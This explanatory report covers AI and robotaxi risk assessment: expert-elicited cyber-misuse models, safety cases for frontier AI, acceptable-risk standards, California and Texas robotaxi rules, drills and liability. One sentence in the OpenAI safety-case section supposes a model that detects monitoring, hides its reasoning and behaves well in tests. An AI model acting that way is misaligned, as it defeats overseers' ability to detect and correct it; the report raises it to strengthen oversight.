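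Their method therefore starts from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, rather than from its components. Assessors trace how these three things could each lead to harm in society. They then assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, which can each span a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Wide bands suit the available evidence better than precise probabilities, but assessors must still choose bands for events that have never happened.

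Risk modelling has gone furthest for cyberattacks by people who use AI, one of the most developed areas according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models as simulated expert panels. This is misuse rather than an autonomous system failing by itself, but the difficulties are instructive. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by highly capable organisations. Each model calculates the expected damage per year as

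attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of success at each step, such as getting into a network and then gaining control of more machines. Experts estimate how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain benchmark tasks. According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the links between capability and harm are too complex to derive directly, so the researchers rely on expert judgement, as nuclear engineers sometimes do.

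The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for one of the nine models, which concerned ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. Because a single model required up to 50 estimates from each expert, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts for the other eight models. One human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

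To combine the estimates, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's stated ranges, and multiplies them together. The resulting distribution of yearly damage reflects the disagreement between experts. In seven of the nine models, the expected damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI.

In the other two it was lower, probably more because of the method than because of attackers. Murray and colleagues noticed that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. They calculate the average of a range as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Suppose the baseline damage ranges from zero to $20 million and is most likely $1 million, which gives an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert then gives a range from $0.5 million to $3 million and a most likely value of $1.5 million,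 the average is about $1.6 million. The expected damage has fallen by about 60% even though the most likely damage has risen by half.

Human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder. They also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the other guesses and width of the range averaged only 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline value they had started from, which may have been an oversight.

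The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Such gaps grow because the model multiplies the factors. If one expert's estimate is twice another's on each of four factors, the first expert's result is 16 times as high. The human experts' predicted increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' prediction. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now.

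### Safety cases

A regulator who receives a risk estimate also needs a reason to believe it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the idea to the most advanced AI systems.

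The top claim might be that dispatch software is safe enough for one city. Narrower claims support it, such as that the software handles ordinary calls correctly and that staff can take over in a power cut. Each has its own evidence, which can include numbers from tests and fault trees. The argument must also show why those numbers apply in this city, and most of the assumptions about novelty are made in that step.

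People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may overlook its weak points. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that traditional cases worked well for conventional systems but struggled with autonomous systems that use machine learning. In their method, reviewers search for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument, such as the fact that staff last practised with radios five years ago.

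If further evidence refutes a defeater (a doubt about a claim in the assurance case), the claim stands. If the doubt is justified, the developers have to change the system or the argument. Until they resolve it, neither the claim nor any claim that depends on it has support. They may accept a minor doubt they cannot remove, but only after assessing the risk it poses. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can capture confidence in an assurance case, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

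Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such confidence anyway in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They took a small part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and switching the system off within one more. With the supporting assumptions, the argument has seven components, all of which must hold.

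Multiplying invented confidence levels of between 60% and 90% for the components gives about 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method, which remains valid when the doubts are connected, adds up the doubts instead and gives zero. Reaching 95% for the claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, or about 99.95% in each for a full case with 100 such components. This arithmetic gives a developer who states more assumptions a lower score than one who leaves them out, which is a strong reason not to compare cases by their scores. Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, which can raise confidence as long as the arguments don't share a flaw.

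They also describe a circular problem. Nobody can test an AI for unknown attacks, so the safety case relies on monitoring to catch them after release. But monitoring might miss them, and accepting that possibility requires a risk assessment that would need to cover the same unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from whatever happens. In a dispatch centre, staff who can work by radio provide some protection even against failures that no one anticipated.

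AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability, which would make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

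The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover training, not deployment. They recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that this would be enough but thought full implementation would be far better than current practice.

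In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. The company relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. A reviewer should ask what could defeat several of these layers together. For example, a model that detects monitoring might both hide its reasoning and behave well in tests.

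### Is a weak number better than none?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when a decision cannot wait, people have to use rough and disputed expert probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to draw on when they warned against the launch in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so using the engineers' rough estimate would have led to better decisions.

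Numbers also make disagreements easier to locate. Two people who both call a risk "low" may mean very different things, but if they build fault trees that give different results, the trees must differ in a particular branch or input. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing figures that they don't want anyone to rely on yet. Barrett and colleagues found that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case even when the resulting figure is hard to defend.

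The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 is also the best argument against giving a number, because it made a dangerous vehicle look safe. Readers tend to forget the warnings attached to a figure once it appears in a summary, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study's comparison with meteorites. A company that wants approval has an incentive to pick favourable inputs, and a small change in β or in one expert's range can change the result greatly without looking unreasonable.

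Weak numbers are most useful for comparing options. In the dispatch centre, removing half of the common causes would roughly halve the chance that both backups fail. Adding a third backup with the same weaknesses would barely reduce the chance that every backup fails. This holds for β from about 1% to 30%, so the centre can decide how to spend its money without knowing the true value.

Approval is more demanding because the regulator has to compare the absolute risk with a limit. If the limit for both backups failing is 1 in 1,000 demands, the range from 1 in 91,000 to 1 in 3,300 is well below it. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the range extends above and below it, so the regulator can't tell whether the system meets the limit. Neither conclusion applies during an earthquake, when the chance that both fail is 1 in 4.

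## Who decides how much unproven risk is acceptable?

Lawmakers and regulators usually decide how much risk is acceptable by setting a numerical limit, requiring every reasonable precaution, or comparing the machine with a human. These standards differ in the evidence they require and in what happens when that evidence is missing.

### How each standard treats missing data

The limit for aircraft, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that about 100 different failures could each bring down an aircraft, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one per billion hours for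 each.

Manufacturers support the figure with component records and fault trees. They don't have to demonstrate it for software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI system, because nobody could test for long enough. Regulators accept a very strict development process instead, so for software the figure is a target that nobody has confirmed by measurement. The figure also applies only to failures that engineers have listed, so a condition nobody thought of doesn't count against the limit.

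British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, courts have taken this to mean that an employer must pay for a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose a robotaxi company could keep extra remote staff on call for blackouts at $1 million a year. If the staff would prevent one death every 20 years, and preventing a death is worth $13 million (roughly the US transport department's figure), the benefit is $650,000 a year. The cost is about 1.5 times the benefit, so the company should pay. If they would prevent only one every 2,000 years, the cost is about 150 times the benefit, and the company could reasonably refuse.

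Nobody knows which of these frequencies is right. Under British law, a company on trial for doing too little has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so missing data count against whoever wants to skip the precaution.

The comparison with humans is the easiest to explain, though it depends on which humans. An average across all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 aims instead for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Applying this standard requires crash data for both automated cars and human drivers, which is feasible for injuries and much harder for deaths. There is little data on how either performs in rare emergencies, since hardly anyone has measured how well people drive on earthquake-damaged streets, and these emergencies barely affect average crash rates.

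### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, across 500 possible futures. Early deployment saved more lives in nearly all of them, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This is because human drivers keep killing people during the wait, and the cars improve faster once they are on the road.

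This rule is hard to apply because nobody knows at launch whether a car is 10% safer. Waymo's cars still haven't driven far enough to show a 10% reduction in deaths. Koopman has also argued that a good average safety record does not excuse a car that drives negligently or shifts risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people.

In 2023, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road-safety agency, pointed out that robotaxis stop when they cannot resolve their uncertainty, and that a stopped car can block emergency vehicles. Wansley and his co-author's 2025 proposal for simulated emergencies follows from this concern. According to Smart Cities Dive, they would also require companies that supply automated driving for private cars to take part.

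The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different delays in mind. Suppose a city has 30 road deaths a year, and robotaxis then take over a fifth of the driving and halve the death rate on those miles. They save three lives a year, or 90 in 30 years. If one major earthquake happens in that time and stalled robotaxis cause 20 deaths by blocking ambulances and fire engines, the fleet still saves 70 lives overall, so banning it would be a mistake. Waiting ten years for a nearly perfect car would mean 30 more deaths.

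But a six-month delay to rehearse an emergency results in only 1.5 additional deaths, so it is worthwhile if it prevents two of the 20 earthquake deaths. Someone who accepts Kalra and Groves's way of counting lives should therefore support a short delay for emergency tests, provided the tests find something to fix.

Companies reasonably worry that a regulator can always add another disaster scenario to such tests. A fixed list of exercises with a deadline would address most of this concern.

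In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorised Waymo's driverless service although it was "concerned about potential risks, known and unknown". In effect, the state commission accepted a risk on San Francisco's behalf, over the city's objection and without being able to quantify it. In the city's challenge to the decision, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency objected that the commission had set no conditions to measure or reduce those risks, despite evidence that driverless cars had run over fire hoses. The authorisation has withstood legal challenge, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision in its current proceeding.

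### Who bears the risk, and who answers for it

Robotaxi passengers choose to ride, but a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stalled robotaxi did not agree to the risk and gains nothing from the trip. Stalled cars also burden the city, because firefighters have to leave their own work to move them. SFCTA reports that Waymo and city officials agreed at the March hearing that the company relies too much on emergency crews to do this.

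When software makes a fatal decision, the blame can fall on the nearest person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A dispatcher who has ten seconds to approve the software's choice of ambulance could easily become one too.

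Newer traffic laws hold a company responsible instead. In Texas, when the automated system is driving, police issue the ticket to the holder of the state authorisation, according to Texas DMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which it must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, although he saw some merit in the argument that keeping count of violations is enough to motivate it.

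### What current rules require

None of the main rules requires proof that a system's failures are rare:

| Rule | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for emergency-call and dispatch software | tests and a self-assessment | duties begin on 2 December 2027 |
| ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles | tests and a search for unknown hazards | published in 2022, voluntary in the US |
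| UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products | a safety case and monitoring in use | first published in 2020, voluntary in the US |
| California's motor vehicle rules | test miles, a safety case, a plan for emergency crews and regular reports | adopted in April 2026, emergency provisions in force since July |
| California's SB 1246 | local support staff and reports to cities, with fines for blocking emergency crews | signed in 2026, takes effect in July 2028 |
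| Texas's SB 2807 | a plan for emergency crews and a self-certification | enforced since 28 May 2026 |

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls, sets dispatch priorities or triages emergency patients. The provider must identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, test the system against thresholds chosen beforehand, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Act sets no number for that level, and providers of dispatch software assess their own compliance. The provider is therefore the first to decide how much risk a caller should bear, although authorities can challenge that decision later.

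The Act also requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can include backup plans. An earthquake is clearly foreseeable in Lisbon, so a provider there would struggle to justify leaving it out. Providers do not have to comply yet, because an amending law postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Driverless cars mostly come under separate EU rules for approving vehicles.

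ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera misreads a scene. It divides scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to make the known hazards safe and to find the unknown ones, for instance by driving widely and varying conditions in simulation. A company following the standard sets its own criterion for when the remaining risk is low enough.

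UL 4600, written mainly by Koopman, calls for a safety case and for measurements that show when one of the case's assumptions no longer holds. Suppose the company's safety case assumed that remote staff answer cars within 30 seconds. If the company had tracked response times during the blackout, it would have seen soon after 5 pm that this assumption was false.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers. The DMV now requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For heavy trucks, each distance is 500,000 miles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show with 95% confidence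 that a car crashes no more than once in about 17,000 miles. Human drivers in the US have a police-reported crash roughly every 500,000 miles, so the test can reject very unsafe systems but can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The safety case has to provide that evidence.

The emergency provisions, in force since 1 July, are more specific. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can close an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. During the blackout, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline about once every ten minutes between 3 pm and 8 pm. One person assigned only to those calls could probably have answered most of them quickly, so the 30-second rule is a modest demand. The two-minute rule may achieve less than it seems to, because a company can send the instruction on time even if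 its cars are stuck.

Under SB 1246, cities will be able to impose fines when a robotaxi blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, which is a very long time for a patient in cardiac arrest. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000. The law also requires local technicians and notice to cities of fleet-wide failures (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The ambulance's 40-minute delay in the blackout would probably have qualified for a fine. The blockage of the fire engine near Grant Avenue might not have, since the recorded times cover less than half an hour.

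The CPUC's proceeding remains open. In February 2026 SFMTA asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority. The proposed decision of 4 September covers exemptions, reinstating permits, changes to operating conditions, airports and vehicles built without driver controls, but not emergency planning. The proposal had no legal effect until the commissioners approved it, which they could do no earlier than 8 October.

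Texas asks for much less. Companies certify that their vehicles meet the legal requirements and file a plan for how emergency crews should handle the vehicles. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 such plans in February, including Waymo's and Tesla's. Austin wanted companies to train local crews before deployment and provide a 24-hour emergency contact, and Dallas wanted crash histories. The Texas DMV replied that it had no power to require any of these. The Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) confirms that the agency now enforces the authorisation requirement and has opened a public complaint process.

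Texas also regulates each vehicle individually rather than the fleet. According to the Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a company must report adding a car, but the agency may act only against operation that could result in serious bodily injury. In a blackout like San Francisco's, each car may wait at a junction, and together they could block the way to a hospital. It could still be hard to show that any one of them might seriously hurt somebody.

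Illinois's audit law for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, relies on reports by outside auditors. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but the audit does not produce a failure rate. A developer could follow its procedures perfectly and still deploy an agent that fails in an earthquake.

### Staged expansion and re-approval

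Even if nobody can prove that a risk is small, a regulator can limit how many people it affects while evidence accumulates. Staged expansion does this by starting with a few cars in easy conditions. But experience at one stage may be a poor guide to the risks at the next, as Waymo's first year on California's freeways shows.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Two months later, the CPUC asked whether companies should file a new attestation when they change their operating conditions, and gave freeways as an example. Waymo opposed the idea, arguing that the requirement makes sense for newcomers but not for companies that have already established their cars' experience on the road.

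In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and resumed freeway rides in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

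The ban worked in a limited sense. It took the cars off the freeways within a week, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction zones. But extensive driving on city streets had not prepared the cars for freeway closures, and neither the pause nor the recall had fixed the problem. A test before the cars returned in July might have revealed it. If the cars encountered 300 representative closures without entering any, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they enter no more than one in 100. A specialist behind the wheel could keep such a test safe.

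Requiring full approval for every software update would probably stop all updates, including useful ones. It is more practical to require approval only for changes that could invalidate old evidence, such as a new type of road or a much larger fleet.

### Limits on fleet size

The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, as well as where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Shrinking a fleet puts fewer people at risk, but it doesn't make the remaining cars safer. In August 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request after one of its cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in the city, and the DMV suspended the company's permits.

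A limit on fleet size is more useful when the danger comes from the number of cars. In the earlier queueing example, ten remote staff could keep 400 cars moving in a blackout. A regulator could set the limit at 400 and raise it as the company hires more remote staff. SFMTA similarly proposed emergency plans that match the size of the fleet and change as it grows.

Without such a link, a fleet can grow so quickly that its total crashes rise even as its crash rate per mile falls. For example, a fleet that drives four times as far with a crash rate a quarter lower has three times as many crashes. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year. In August 2026, Waymo won approval to expand further in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and to offer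 service in Sacramento and San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026).

### Emergency drills

Some of the best evidence for drills comes from outside AI. In 1987 emergency services in Sioux City, Iowa, rehearsed their response to an airliner crash. Two years later a United Airlines jet crashed there, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Local officials gave the drill some of the credit, but hundreds of National Guard members also happened to be on duty at the airport, so it's unclear from this one case how much the drill helped.

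A drill for robotaxis would be fairly simple. The city could place 30 calls to the hotline while the company's test cars send hundreds of requests to remote staff, then measure how long the callers and cars wait. The drill would test whether the company has enough staff for an emergency, whatever its cause, so the organisers wouldn't have to predict the next disaster.

Waymo told the commission that it has a round-the-clock team of incident managers with at least 100 years of combined experience in public safety, supported by over 100 other specialists. Their experience is valuable, but it doesn't show how long a dispatcher will wait on hold during an earthquake. SFMTA observed that companies cooperate best with cities while a permit decision is pending, which is a good reason to hold drills before each expansion.

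### Sharing data on stopped cars

San Francisco can't plan well for stalled cars if it doesn't know where they stalled and for how long. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its total number of stops during the blackout, but it still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved one of its cars, while city records show at least four. Comparing the records case by case might quickly resolve the discrepancy.

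Crash reporting shows that disclosure can be useful. The Los Angeles Times based its finding about Waymo's crash rate on data that federal rules require companies to report. California's new rules require reports on immobilised vehicles and miles driven, which would allow a similar calculation for stops. To help with emergency planning, the reports also need to include the location and duration of each stop, and cities need access to them.

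### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes, so the company has a reason to prevent that harm even when no regulator has thought of it. This can work well for ordinary crashes. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers, so insurers already have data for setting prices. Texas requires autonomous vehicles to carry the same kind of liability cover as other vehicles with a similar use.

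Delayed ambulances are a harder case. Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes and the patient dies. The patient would have had a 30% chance of surviving if the ambulance had come on time, but had no chance after the delay. There is then a 30% chance that the delay caused the death. In a civil court, the family usually has to prove that the delay more likely than not caused the death, so they would lose. In 100 such cases, the delays would cause about 30 deaths, and the company might pay for none of them. Some courts compensate people for a lost chance of survival, but many limit this to medical malpractice.

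The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They let a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant still has to show that the defect or link is likely, and a 30% chance may not be enough.

Insurers also have trouble covering disasters. An insurer can cover thousands of separate crashes because they rarely all happen in the same week. A blackout or a bad software update can affect every car at once, and past claims are little guide to the cost. The insurer may cap what it pays or exclude such events, which leaves the rest of the loss with the insured company or, if that company can't pay, with the people it harmed.
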